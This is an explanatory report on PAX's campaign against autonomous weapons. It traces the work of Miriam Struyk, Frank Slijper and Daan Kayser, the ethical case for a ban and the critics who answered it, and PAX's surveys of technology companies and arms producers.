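# The work of Miriam Struyk, Daan Kayser and Frank Slijper on autonomous weapons at PAX

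## PAX, the founding of the campaign and the roles of the three

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation formed by the merger of two Christian peace movements, Pax Christi Netherlands and the Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad (Interchurch Peace Council). It was called IKV Pax Christi until 2014. According to PAX's *Organization*, its staff work from the Netherlands, Brussels and New York and with local partners in conflict areas. Since 2011 they have also worked on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a person approving the attack. Three people shaped that work. Miriam Struyk helped set up the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and argued the ethical case for a ban. Frank Slijper researched the companies that build the technology. Daan Kayser led the project and pressed for a treaty on human control.

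PAX already had long experience of campaigning against particular weapons. Struyk joined in 1996, after the war in the former Yugoslavia, and worked in the Balkans before returning to run the organisation's lobbying. She then built and led its disarmament department, as PAX said when it later promoted her. The department co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, and Struyk played a leading part in its work. This alliance of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) was behind the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter smaller bomblets over a wide area. She also developed campaigns to stop banks and funds from investing in the makers of cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Banning Nuclear & Autonomous Weapons With Richard Moyes And Miriam Struyk*. Her team also worked on arms exports, depleted uranium and the use of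 explosive weapons in towns.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and the CCW

PAX's *Killer Robots* defines autonomous weapons as systems that detect a target and apply force to it based on sensor inputs, without direct human inputs. Once a person switches the weapon on, it can attack for some time afterwards whenever its sensors detect something that fits its target description, so the user does not know exactly where or when it will attack. Nobody makes the final decision on a particular attack, whereas an ordinary armed drone, though it has no pilot on board, has an operator who decides whether to fire and who may be thousands of kilometres away.

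People in the field often describe the difference in terms of a loop. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does not fire until someone approves. With a human "on the loop", it fires unless someone stops it. Struyk and Ekelhof (2013) pointed out in *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar* (The robotisation of the army, a real danger) that on some systems the operator has only a few seconds to veto. With the human "out of the loop", no one has the chance to stop the weapon. The campaign uses "fully autonomous weapon" and "killer robot" for a weapon that works without meaningful human control. Such control requires enough human understanding, judgment and power to intervene that a person is responsible for the attack.

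Some existing weapons are hard to classify under this scheme. Since the 1980s, the Dutch navy has used the Goalkeeper, a gun built by Thales Nederland that shoots down incoming missiles and can operate almost without human input. Struyk and Ekelhof called such systems "automatic" and distinguished them from killer robots, because they perform a fixed task in a confined space by a fixed algorithm and a person can still step in. PAX's present definition makes no such exception. A Goalkeeper in automatic mode fires on sensor data, so it now counts as an autonomous weapon, presumably one that PAX wants to regulate rather than ban. The meaning of "autonomous" in these texts broadened over the decade.

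States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework to which they add protocols on particular weapons. Its fourth protocol, of 1995, bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Campaigners value it because states agreed on it before armies had used the weapon on any scale. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

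### The report of May 2011

PAX's first publication on the subject was mostly about drones. In *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* (2011), Cor Oudes and Wim Zwijnenburg, policy officers in Struyk's team, surveyed the unmanned aircraft, vehicles and boats that armies were buying and asked whether these made civilians in war zones safer or less safe. Struyk wrote the foreword, and Oudes and Zwijnenburg thanked Slijper, who did not yet work for PAX, for his comments.

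In a short section on autonomy, Oudes and Zwijnenburg gave several reasons why armies would want more of it. A robot that needs less steering needs fewer operators and so costs less. It reacts faster than a person and can process more data at once. It can also keep working when the enemy jams its signal, or under water, where radio hardly reaches. They reported that the US Air Force assumed it would be operating autonomous armed aircraft by 2047. They themselves thought complete autonomy was "still far away" and that a human would "probably always be needed" as the last link, especially for hostile acts. Even so, they asked how a nearly automatic system could tell a combatant from a civilian.

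The question remains relevant, but the forecast has held up less well. PAX now cites the Kargu, an attack drone used in Libya. According to a UN report, its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to the operator. This shows that the human "last link" was less secure than the two had supposed, though it doesn't establish how the drones behaved in any given strike.

PAX came early to the subject, but others had raised the alarm and proposed a ban before it did. Four academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro, formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, called for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons" in an April 2011 article. Article 36, a small British organisation that works on the harm weapons do, made the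 same demand in March 2012. PAX's 2011 report was more cautious. Its introduction described the spread of unmanned planes and robots as inevitable and expressed hope of steering it, and in her foreword, Struyk called for a political and public discussion.

### From New York to London

The coalition began at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch, where she directed advocacy on arms, invited a dozen activists from a handful of NGOs to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They agreed to set up a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which at that point had no funds, staff or website. PAX usually dates the founding to 2013, the year of the public launch. *Killer Robots* (Struyk and Ekelhof 2014) puts the New York meeting in October 2011, which must be a mistake.

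A month after the meeting, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a preemptive ban. The US Department of Defense issued its first written policy on autonomy in weapons shortly afterwards. The new coalition then invited other NGOs to London for a working conference on 22 April 2013, the day before its launch. Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, counted 65 participants from 30 groups. Only ICRAC sent more people than IKV Pax Christi, which sent four: Struyk, the policy advisers Roos Boer and Wim Zwijnenburg, and an intern, Merel Ekelhof.

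Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch set out a plan much like the one that had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. A broad coalition of NGOs would find a core group of friendly governments, bring in the Red Cross and UN agencies, and push for a new treaty. Goose admitted that the absence of the weapons both helped and hindered the campaign. Campaigners could act before anyone was hurt, but they had no victims and hardly any government policy to point to. The lawyers in the room thought it was too early to define exactly what they wanted to ban, since negotiators usually leave definitions to the end.

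In London in 2013, Brian Wood of Amnesty International doubted how well the model of the landmine campaign would work for robotic weapons. Dozens of countries had made landmines, which are simple devices, but only a few were developing robotic weapons. He named the United States, Israel, Russia, China and South Korea. He asked how campaigners could get those states to join talks on banning weapons they were trying to build, and nobody there had a full answer.

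The public launch followed on 23 April. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using these weapons, through an international treaty and through national laws. It gave four main reasons:

- Robots lack the judgment to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain.
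- Nobody could say who answers for a robot's unlawful killing.
- One country's deployment would push others into an arms race.
- Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily.

PAX has since changed its demand to a ban on some autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest. This report covers that change in its account of Kayser's work.

A steering committee of nine organisations made the decisions. The five international members were Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The four national members were Article 36, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, Mines Action Canada and IKV Pax Christi. Wareham was the coordinator.

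In November 2013, seven months after the launch, the members of the CCW agreed to hold talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the first round took place in May 2014. Struyk (2014), in *Side event Killer Robots at CCW, May 15 2014*, addressed delegates there under the organisation's new name. The campaign can take only part of the credit for how quickly governments responded. Wareham writes that she and her colleagues were "pushing on an open door", because officials and serving officers had been waiting for NGOs to mobilise and some armed forces were already arguing about the subject among themselves.

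### Struyk as co-founder

PAX has a solid claim to be a founder of the campaign because it sat on the first steering committee. Struyk's personal claim is less certain. The author note to her February 2014 article with Ekelhof describes her as "co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Three months earlier, the note to their Dutch article had described her as a "bestuurslid", or board member, of the campaign, which probably refers to PAX's seat on the steering committee. Author notes are weak evidence because they tend to come from the authors or their employers. When the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, later interviewed Struyk and Richard Moyes of Article 36, it credited Moyes with helping to found the campaign and Struyk with her work on cluster munitions and investment.

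It is not certain that Struyk was in New York. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said at its launch that representatives of seven of its nine steering organisations had founded it there, but it did not name the seven. Wareham mentions a dozen activists but names none of them. PAX was more likely than not one of the seven organisations, but it is not known who would have represented it.

The London conference shows more clearly that Struyk was helping to run the campaign. It had eight workshop topics, each with two leaders, and only five people led two topics. Four of them came from Human Rights Watch or Article 36. The fifth was Struyk, who led the workshop on moral and ethical questions with Asaro and the one on messaging and communications with Wareham.

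Her contribution to the discussions is harder to identify, because participants had agreed not to attribute remarks and Asaro and Wareham delivered the summaries. The ethics group preferred an argument based on human rights to one about how many lives the weapons might save or take. The messaging group mostly liked the campaign's combative name. Wareham also reported that the campaign would not extend its demand to armed drones, which PAX's 2011 report had discussed together with robots.

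The launch list of spokespersons, however, includes nobody from PAX. Most of the organisations on the steering committee had no spokesperson either, since all nine people on the list came from four organisations (Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC and the Nobel Women's Initiative).

Struyk can fairly be called a co-founder in the sense that she led one founding organisation's share of the work, but it would be wrong to infer that she initiated the campaign. Human Rights Watch called the first meeting and supplied the coordinator, and its staff organised the London conference with Laura Boillot of Article 36.

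### Careers and colleagues

Struyk was the only one of the three on the PAX delegation in London. The participants' list gives her title as programme director, which then seems to have meant head of the disarmament programme, since she joined PAX's top management only later. In that later role she partly succeeded Freek Landmeter. PAX illustrated the news of his departure with a photograph from September 2016, so she cannot have been promoted before then. She continued to lead the killer robots programme when she moved. In the winter of 2019 she was still signing PAX (2019), the organisation's magazine, as director of programmes. In May 2024 PAX's supervisory board decided to have a single director, a post that Rolien Sasse now holds. Struyk does not appear on PAX's current list of leaders, and it is unclear what post she held in 2025 and 2026.

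Slijper came from research on the arms trade. He graduated in economics in 1993, specialising in Dutch military procurement, and worked for the Campagne tegen Wapenhandel, the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade. In 2003 he co-wrote a handbook on Dutch arms exports, based on 16,000 pages of formerly secret documents that the government had released under the freedom of information act. *The emerging EU Military-Industrial Complex* (Slijper, 2005) describes the arms industry's lobbying in Brussels. He found that a working group on defence, preparing the European constitution, had heard 13 experts, three from the arms industry and none from civil society. He later studied military artificial intelligence in the same way, by reading official and company documents to see who benefits.

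Frank Slijper was not yet at PAX when the campaign started. openDemocracy's *Frank Slijper* describes him as a senior researcher at the Campagne tegen Wapenhandel in the year of the launch. He later moved to PAX. PAX's *Arms Trade*, from about 2024 or later, lists him as project leader for the arms trade, so autonomous weapons have been one part of a wider job.

Kayser's work belongs to the long diplomatic phase after the founding, and he does not appear among the participants in London. He is project leader for autonomous weapons in PAX's humanitarian disarmament team, according to his author page at Clingendael Spectator, a Dutch magazine on world politics. PAX's page on killer robots, updated since the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, gives him the same title. The magazine credits both him and Struyk with an article on how much autonomy to give weapon systems, so their time on the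 subject overlapped.

Other people at PAX did much of the work. After the 2011 report, Zwijnenburg wrote about the spread of drones and the effects of war on the environment. Boer was still active twelve years after London. On 3 September 2025 she delivered a statement to the CCW for the whole campaign, as PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025) records, and asked states for a specific prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Ekelhof, a master's student in law during her internship, co-wrote both of Struyk's early articles and then *Deadly Decisions*, the report that set out PAX's objections to killer robots at length.

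## Miriam Struyk's ethical case for a ban

Struyk made her case for a ban in two texts from 2014, a policy paper of about thirty pages and a short talk. In the policy paper, *Deadly Decisions*, Ekelhof and Struyk (2014) raised eight objections to killer robots. PAX presented the paper at the campaign's conference in London on 26 February, according to PAX's *Stop killer robots while we still can*. In an article from the same month, Struyk and Ekelhof still called the paper by its working title, *Outsourcing Morality*, which arguably fits the argument better.

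As the footnotes show, most of the arguments came from other people, including Noel Sharkey of ICRAC and Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings. Ekelhof is also listed first on the paper. Struyk's own contribution is clearest in her CCW talk of 15 May, *Side event Killer Robots at CCW* (2014), where she put the ethical objection far above the other seven.

### The eight objections

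Ekelhof and Struyk arranged their objections chronologically, from the decision to go to war to the war's aftermath. Grouping the objections by the reasons behind them makes it easier to see which ones better technology could remove.

The first, "Killing without a heart", rests on principle. Even in a drone strike, a person decides to kill, and Ekelhof and Struyk hold that a person always should. They mention the argument that a robot will not panic or take revenge, but reply that a commander can still send one out in anger. They add that emotions drive some soldiers to atrocities but also restrain others, such as those in Syria who deserted when the state ordered them to kill civilians.

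Ekelhof and Struyk also appeal to public revulsion. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, most American respondents opposed autonomous weapons, and those with a military background opposed them most. Under the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war, states are to judge new means of warfare by the "dictates of the public conscience". Ekelhof and Struyk conclude that pursuing a weapon that citizens reject so strongly should count as a violation of international law, but one poll in one country is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

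The arguments from distinction and proportionality rest on the limits of machines. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Because insurgents hide among civilians, a weapon would have to understand the situation and people's intentions, not just recognise shapes. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged this by what a reasonable person would have done, and nobody can turn that into a formula such as three dead children per militant. When a soldier puts his hands up, the lawful response changes at once, and programmers cannot foresee every such change.

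Struyk makes stronger claims about machines in the shorter texts. In the body of the paper, Ekelhof and Struyk think it "highly unlikely" that robots could follow the law better than people, and "difficult to determine" whether they will ever be able to weigh proportionality. In the boxed conclusions to the same chapters, they state that robots cannot do it. In Geneva, Struyk said she believed robots never would.

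The accountability objection rests partly on the principle that somebody should answer for an unlawful killing and partly on how machines behave. Ekelhof and Struyk consider who could be held responsible. They argue that punishing the robot is meaningless and that no single programmer knows all the millions of lines of code. The manufacturer cannot control the weapon after the sale and can warn the buyer of its limits. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Much of this argument comes from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, who compared blaming the makers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

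The other four objections concern what governments and armed groups would do with the weapons:

- **A lower threshold for war.** A government that risks no soldiers faces no coffins and no traumatised veterans, so voters and parliament resist a war less.
- **Lack of transparency.** No soldiers come home to tell what happened, and states need not publish their legal reviews of new weapons. US military lawyers approved the Predator drone and the Hellfire missile separately, then decided that the combination needed no new review.
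- **Fear and retaliation.** People living under the machines would be terrified, then angry, and some would strike back at civilians in the country that sent them.
- **Proliferation.** Others could copy the weapons cheaply, and nobody could predict what would happen when two unknown algorithms fought each other.

The evidence for fear and secrecy comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. Those drones had human operators, so the strikes are better evidence about killing from a distance than about autonomy.

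Ekelhof and Struyk recommended that states negotiate the comprehensive ban the campaign had demanded at its launch, and observe a moratorium, even on research, until a treaty exists. They also recommended that states write national policies and start working out what "meaningful human control" means.

### When the machine obeys the law

Struyk told the diplomats that the ethical objection would hold "even if these machines would be able to comply with IHL" (international humanitarian law). She had two main reasons. The first was that the law sets only a minimum. A soldier may be allowed to fire and still choose not to, or may refuse an order to shoot fellow citizens. The second was dignity, because she argued that it demeans everyone to know that they could become "collateral damage in the calculations of a machine", and that it also demeans the soldiers and civilians in whose name the machine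 kills.

The argument from restraint is partly a prediction that more people will die if nobody can show mercy. An engineer could answer it by programming a robot to hold its fire more often than the law requires. That would not answer the argument from dignity, so Struyk's central claim has to depend on dignity.

She also warned against reducing a moral question to a legal one. This is roughly what happened in the talks, if Human Rights Watch (2025) is right that the CCW has "focused narrowly on military, legal, and technological aspects".

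A made-up example shows how much of the case for a ban depends on this claim. Suppose soldiers carry out a hundred strikes and kill 20 civilians, while machines carry out a hundred similar strikes and kill 12. The lower toll doesn't by itself answer the objections about distinction and proportionality, because the law judges each attack separately. All 20 deaths caused by the soldiers could be lawful collateral damage, while the 12 caused by the machines could include people misidentified as fighters. But if every machine strike was lawful, neither objection applies. The accountability objection also loses most of its force, since there is no crime to answer for, though it would return with the first serious malfunction.

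The threshold objection still holds. If the machines kill 12 civilians per hundred strikes, their advantage disappears once the government orders about 167 strikes where it would have sent soldiers on 100. If it orders 200, 24 civilians die. The objections about secrecy and fear also still hold, as does the one about proliferation, because a careless army can copy a careful army's weapon and use it badly.

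The objection of principle still stands, but if the number of strikes stays at a hundred, a ban would mean eight more deaths. Ekelhof and Struyk quote Heyns, who wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, nothing can justify using them, not even proof that they save lives on average. They evidently agree, but neither the paper nor the talk explains why dignity should outweigh those eight lives. Struyk could reply that she believes such a case will never arise, but then her argument would rest on the limits of machines rather than on ethics.

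### Arkin, Müller and Sparrow

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was in Geneva the same week to argue the opposite, The Fiscal Times reported in *Here's Why Robots Could Humanize War* (2014). In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls the record of human soldiers dismal. He argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It could also have better sensors and combine more information faster. People under stress tend to fit new facts to what they already believe, and a robot could avoid this. That tendency may have led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, Arkin argues, using them might even be a moral duty.

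Arkin admitted that this would come "not soon and not easily". In a later statement, Arkin (2015) wanted to limit the weapons to narrow missions in wars between states, where they would operate alongside soldiers and with a human override. He was open to a ban if the weapons could not reduce civilian casualties.

Ekelhof and Struyk answer him in a footnote by citing Sharkey, who expected at most limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. They do not answer the idea of narrow missions, but Human Rights Watch and Harvard's IHRC do in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014). They point out that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe lawful strikes on lone targets in an empty desert, but armies went on to use the weapons in populated areas. This is a good reply, though it is much more about how armies behave than about what machines can do.

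Both sides supported a moratorium, but Arkin wanted time for research into whether robots could spare civilians, while Ekelhof and Struyk wanted the research to stop.

In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), the philosopher Vincent Müller disputes the arguments about accountability and the threshold for war. He compares a robot to a bridge. If engineers take due care and an exceptional flood still brings the bridge down, the deaths are an accident and nobody is responsible. We accept such gaps in engineering and medicine, and Müller sees no reason to demand more in war. He would set technical standards, prosecute makers who ignore them and hold soldiers responsible for using a robot outside its limits. Because robots can record everything they do, investigators would know more than after an ordinary battle. He also argues that any weapon that works at a distance makes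 war safer for the side that has it first, and that the risk of war falls again when the other side catches up. He concedes that wars may become more likely in the short run and that cheap, widespread killer robots would be bad.

Struyk seems never to have replied to Müller, but the 2014 paper contains part of an answer. Records help only if a government releases them, and Ekelhof and Struyk doubted that it would. A 2019 strike near Barisha in Syria partly supports that doubt. According to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, American image-recognition software detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends, and a ground commander called in an attack. The friends died and the worker lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review, so even a human decision to attack did not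 guarantee a public account.

On the threshold for using force, Müller is more convincing than the argument as Ekelhof and Struyk put it. They write that with killer robots the military risk seems to "disappear completely", but a drone pilot on another continent already runs almost no risk. A stronger version would start from the number of drones a state can fly. Remotely piloted drones need crews and satellite links, which limit that number, and autonomy loosens the limit.

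Sparrow is the most awkward of the three for Struyk because he supports a ban and she had relied on his earlier work. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) rejects Arkin's standard, arguing that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by pointing out that others kill three. This argument would help Struyk with the first version of the example above, but not with the version in which every strike is lawful.

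Sparrow then asks what is wrong with the weapons even when they hit only legitimate targets. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war we must relate to an enemy as a fellow human being. When a robot picks the target, nobody has decided that this person should die. But the robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it, and officers who fire cruise missiles usually don't know whom they will kill either. So the strong form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing, which is doubtful for a machine that is not a moral agent. Otherwise the case rests on convention. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, much as they feel that mutilating a corpse is disrespectful even though the dead cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks the case from convention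 is strong enough to justify a treaty, though weaker than campaigners would like.

Struyk has no known reply to this either. She speaks of machines making life-and-death decisions and calls the weapons "by nature unethical", a claim that requires the strong form of the argument. Her appeal to public revulsion fits the argument from convention better, but that argument would lose much of its force if people got used to killer robots.

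### The technical claims in 2026

*Deadly Decisions* is most dated on computer vision. Ekelhof and Struyk quoted Sharkey's 2013 remark that vision systems could "just about" tell a human from a car, but not from a statue. By 2016, Sparrow already rejected the claim that machines could never tell military from civilian targets in settings such as air combat or submarine warfare.

People on the ground are harder to identify. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), whose authors include researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested publicly available models on new military images. The bigger models did better, but all of them had trouble with small objects seen from the air. Secret military systems may well be better, but the test covered only finding and classifying objects. A system that finds a man with a rifle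 must still determine whether he is a fighter, a shepherd or someone trying to surrender.

Arkin's hope that machines would spare civilians has little support so far. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Project Maven, the American image-recognition programme involved at Barisha, had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the analysis behind that article, covers the programme's early use in Somalia, where strikes and civilian deaths rose after the software arrived. American policy also changed, so the software may not be to blame. Maven is also not an autonomous weapon, since it assists human targeters. The finding weakens easy promises of precision but does not prove Struyk right.

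The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is even weaker evidence. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this does not establish that AI chose the target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports a warning from critics at a Washington hearing in September that is more relevant to Arkin's human override, since an override does little good if nobody has time to use it.

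Some developers share the doubts about reliability. A joint statement by Amnesty International USA and others quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This judgement is about present systems, whereas Struyk's "never" also covers future ones.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of language models in military decisions, notes that the law of war binds only people. It is therefore also slightly misleading to ask whether a robot can "apply" the rule of distinction. The legal question is whether a commander can use the weapon lawfully, and in a stretch of ocean that holds only enemy warships, the answer may be yes. "Cannot" was therefore too strong for ships and tanks, and "never" is risky to say about anything in AI. The 2014 warning still looks sound for insurgents in a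 crowded town.

### The interfaith declaration

Struyk also announced in her May talk that PAX had started a letter for religious leaders to sign, and that Archbishop Desmond Tutu had responded well. PAX and Pax Christi International launched it as the *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* at the CCW in Geneva on 13 November 2014, and PAX reported more than 70 signatories. The declaration calls robotic warfare "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life", almost exactly Struyk's words in May. It then repeats the objections about distinction, proportionality, accountability and the threshold for war.

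By May 2015, about 108 people and 29 organisations, plus 17 national sections of Pax Christi, had signed PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The count is approximate, partly because a retired Sri Lankan bishop seems to be listed twice. Although the declaration was called interfaith, nearly all the signatories were Christian. The exceptions included a Dutch rabbi, a Buddhist monk and the head of a Muslim foundation in London. One signatory belonged to the Moscow Patriarchate of the Russian Orthodox Church. Kayser was the contact for new signatures.

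The declaration gave the campaign a number to cite. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral Legal Test* (2018) mentions more than 160 religious leaders and organisations demanding a ban, probably the declaration's signatories with a few additions. There is no sign that the declaration changed any government's position. In May 2023, fifteen Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations issued a new appeal, and Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* complained that states had blocked action "year after year". The demand had narrowed by then. The World Council of Churches' *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and for regulation of weapons with limited autonomy.

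The argument from dignity has won more support among religious leaders than among governments. Pope Francis said in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being, and Pope Leo XIV wrote in 2026 that nobody may delegate lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Twenty American religious leaders made the same point to Congress in a letter that Axios (2026) published. PAX probably did not persuade the popes, since Struyk quoted in her talk a Vatican statement to the CCW from 2013, a year before her letter.

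## Frank Slijper's research on arms producers and technology companies

While Struyk's case was about machines in general, Slijper investigated which machines already existed, which companies were making them and what those companies would promise. Between November 2017 and November 2019 he wrote or co-wrote four reports on these questions, using public information such as company websites and the military press. The last three belong to a PAX series called Reprogramming War, which also includes *Conflicted Intelligence*, a report on universities.

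### Weapons and the states that pay for them

In *Where to draw the line*, Slijper (2017) listed weapons that at least partly automate selecting and attacking targets. He sorted them into eight groups, including loitering munitions (armed drones that circle until a target appears and then crash into it), border guns and systems for use against animals. For each weapon he gave the maker, the known buyers and what the maker claimed about automation. PAX commissioned the consultancy Armament Research Services to review the technical basis, and Kayser and Struyk advised.

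Slijper called a weapon "automated" if a person keeps meaningful control over selecting and attacking the target, and "autonomous" if nobody does. He thought weapons were moving from the first kind towards the second and wanted states to draw a clear legal line between them. But he wrote that PAX drew no conclusions about how much control people had over the weapons on his list. This caveat was honest, since he relied largely on what manufacturers chose to publish, but it is awkward in a paper whose main claim is that human control is shrinking.

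The entries don't all show the same trend either. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sold to China in the 1990s, can fly for nine hours and attacks enemy radars by itself. Its successor, the Harop, has an operator who can call off the attack, and IAI says the operator of the newer Mini Harpy can stop it "at any stage". In this family, later models gave operators more control. Slijper could answer that a weapon that homes in on radar signals will rarely mistake a civilian for its target, while one with a camera and recognition software can attack vehicles and people. That seems right, but it would mean that the clearest trend is in what weapons can recognise.

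*State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019), published in April, describes government policy, military projects and ties with companies and universities in the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. It does not rank the seven countries. In C4ISRNET's *We are on the verge of a no-win AI arms race*, Slijper said he couldn't think of a state they had missed. His report on the arms industry later that year opened with a drone from Turkey, which was not among the seven.

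The American chapter is most useful on the wording of policy. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had said there would "always be a man in the loop" in life-and-death decisions. The Pentagon's 2012 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". It does not contain Work's phrase, and a spokesperson advised against saying that it did. Slijper and his co-authors also described ATLAS, an army project meant to let ground vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster than crews do by hand. A person apparently still decides whether to fire, but with less time.

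Slijper and colleagues asked states to agree on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and companies not to help develop them. Quartz's *Killer robots must be stopped, Pax tells the world* then reported that all seven countries "are known to be developing" these weapons, a conclusion Slijper and colleagues had carefully avoided.

### Fifty technology companies

Slijper was the lead author of PAX's *Don’t be evil?*, which he wrote with Alice Beck, Daan Kayser and Maaike Beenes and published in August 2019. The title is an old motto of Google's. They picked fifty companies in 12 countries, whose products ranged from computer hardware and pattern recognition to swarming drones and ground robots, and asked each about its activities and policies. They then sorted the companies by three questions, which PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* sets out:

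1. Is the company developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
2. Does it work on relevant military projects?
3. Has it committed itself not to contribute to such weapons?

Seven companies had a clear commitment and counted as "best practice". Another 21 had the technology and the military work but no commitment, and were of "high concern". The remaining 22 were of "medium concern".

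Amazon is an example of how the sorting worked. Its software was relevant, so the answer to the first question was yes. The answer to the second was yes because Slijper and his co-authors had reported in April that Amazon was working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme. Amazon would not answer the third question. Two yeses and no commitment made it a company of high concern. These answers do not show that Amazon was building a weapon. It could have left the category by publishing a commitment, without giving up any contracts.

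Google published AI Principles in 2018 that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and it told PAX that it had since reviewed more than 100 projects and deals. PAX praised Google for this, but most of the credit belongs to Google's staff. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven in April 2018, as Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* recounts, and Google then let the contract lapse. The letter and the principles both came more than a year before the survey.

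Some of the smaller companies made promises that would be easier to check. VisionLabs, which makes recognition software, said its contracts prohibit military use and that it monitors what its partners build. Animal Dynamics, a drone company with ties to Oxford University, cited a ban on weapons in its charter. SoftBank, which then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business and did not want one. But that statement covered only SoftBank, and in 2021 the company sold control of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai, whose group also includes a maker of military ground robots.

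PAX recommended that companies commit publicly, write a clear policy, and tell employees what they are working on and let them discuss it. PAX wanted the policy to include ethics reviews of new projects and contract clauses against using the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. Kayser argued in *Don’t Be Evil* (Clingendael Spectator, 2019) that public policies would also help keep the debate factual, because everyone could see which technology a company would and would not develop.

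PAX was less cautious in its publicity than in its method. Slijper asked why companies like Microsoft and Amazon were "not denying that they're currently developing these highly controversial weapons", treating their silence as a reason for suspicion. PAX's headline included the words "may be", but the Agence France-Presse story, published in the South China Morning Post as *US tech giants ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’, study finds*, omitted them and stated that Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were among companies "putting the world at risk through killer robot development".

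### Fifty arms producers

Three months later, Slijper (2019) did the same for the arms industry in *Slippery Slope*. He started with the twenty largest producers, added lower-ranked companies active in unmanned systems, and brought the total to fifty with about a dozen small specialists. He asked them only whether they were researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components, and whether they had a policy against contributing to such weapons.

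Eleven companies responded and eight answered the questions. Slijper rated four companies as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. The high-concern companies included Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon in the United States, IAI, Elbit and Rafael in Israel, and STM in Turkey.

The four companies in the best category were QinetiQ, Milrem, Leonardo and the French vehicle maker Arquus. The British company QinetiQ had the firmest policy, a board-approved ban on "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". Milrem, an Estonian maker of small tracked vehicles, said that its software only helps the vehicle drive itself and cannot aim, and that its partners share its values. Yet Slijper reports that Lockheed Martin and Raytheon had just fired missiles from a modified Milrem vehicle. He rated both companies as high concern because they had no clear policy.

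Other replies were vaguer. BAE Systems supported "human input over the use of force", and Slijper notes that input is less than control. A year earlier BAE had told a German organisation that a human should always be in the loop for lethal force. Northrop Grumman denied developing autonomous weapons but had no policy on them. The head of Thales had told journalists that it's "not that difficult to say no to killer robots", but in its written answer the company gave only general principles about AI. Singapore's ST Engineering said it obeyed the law.

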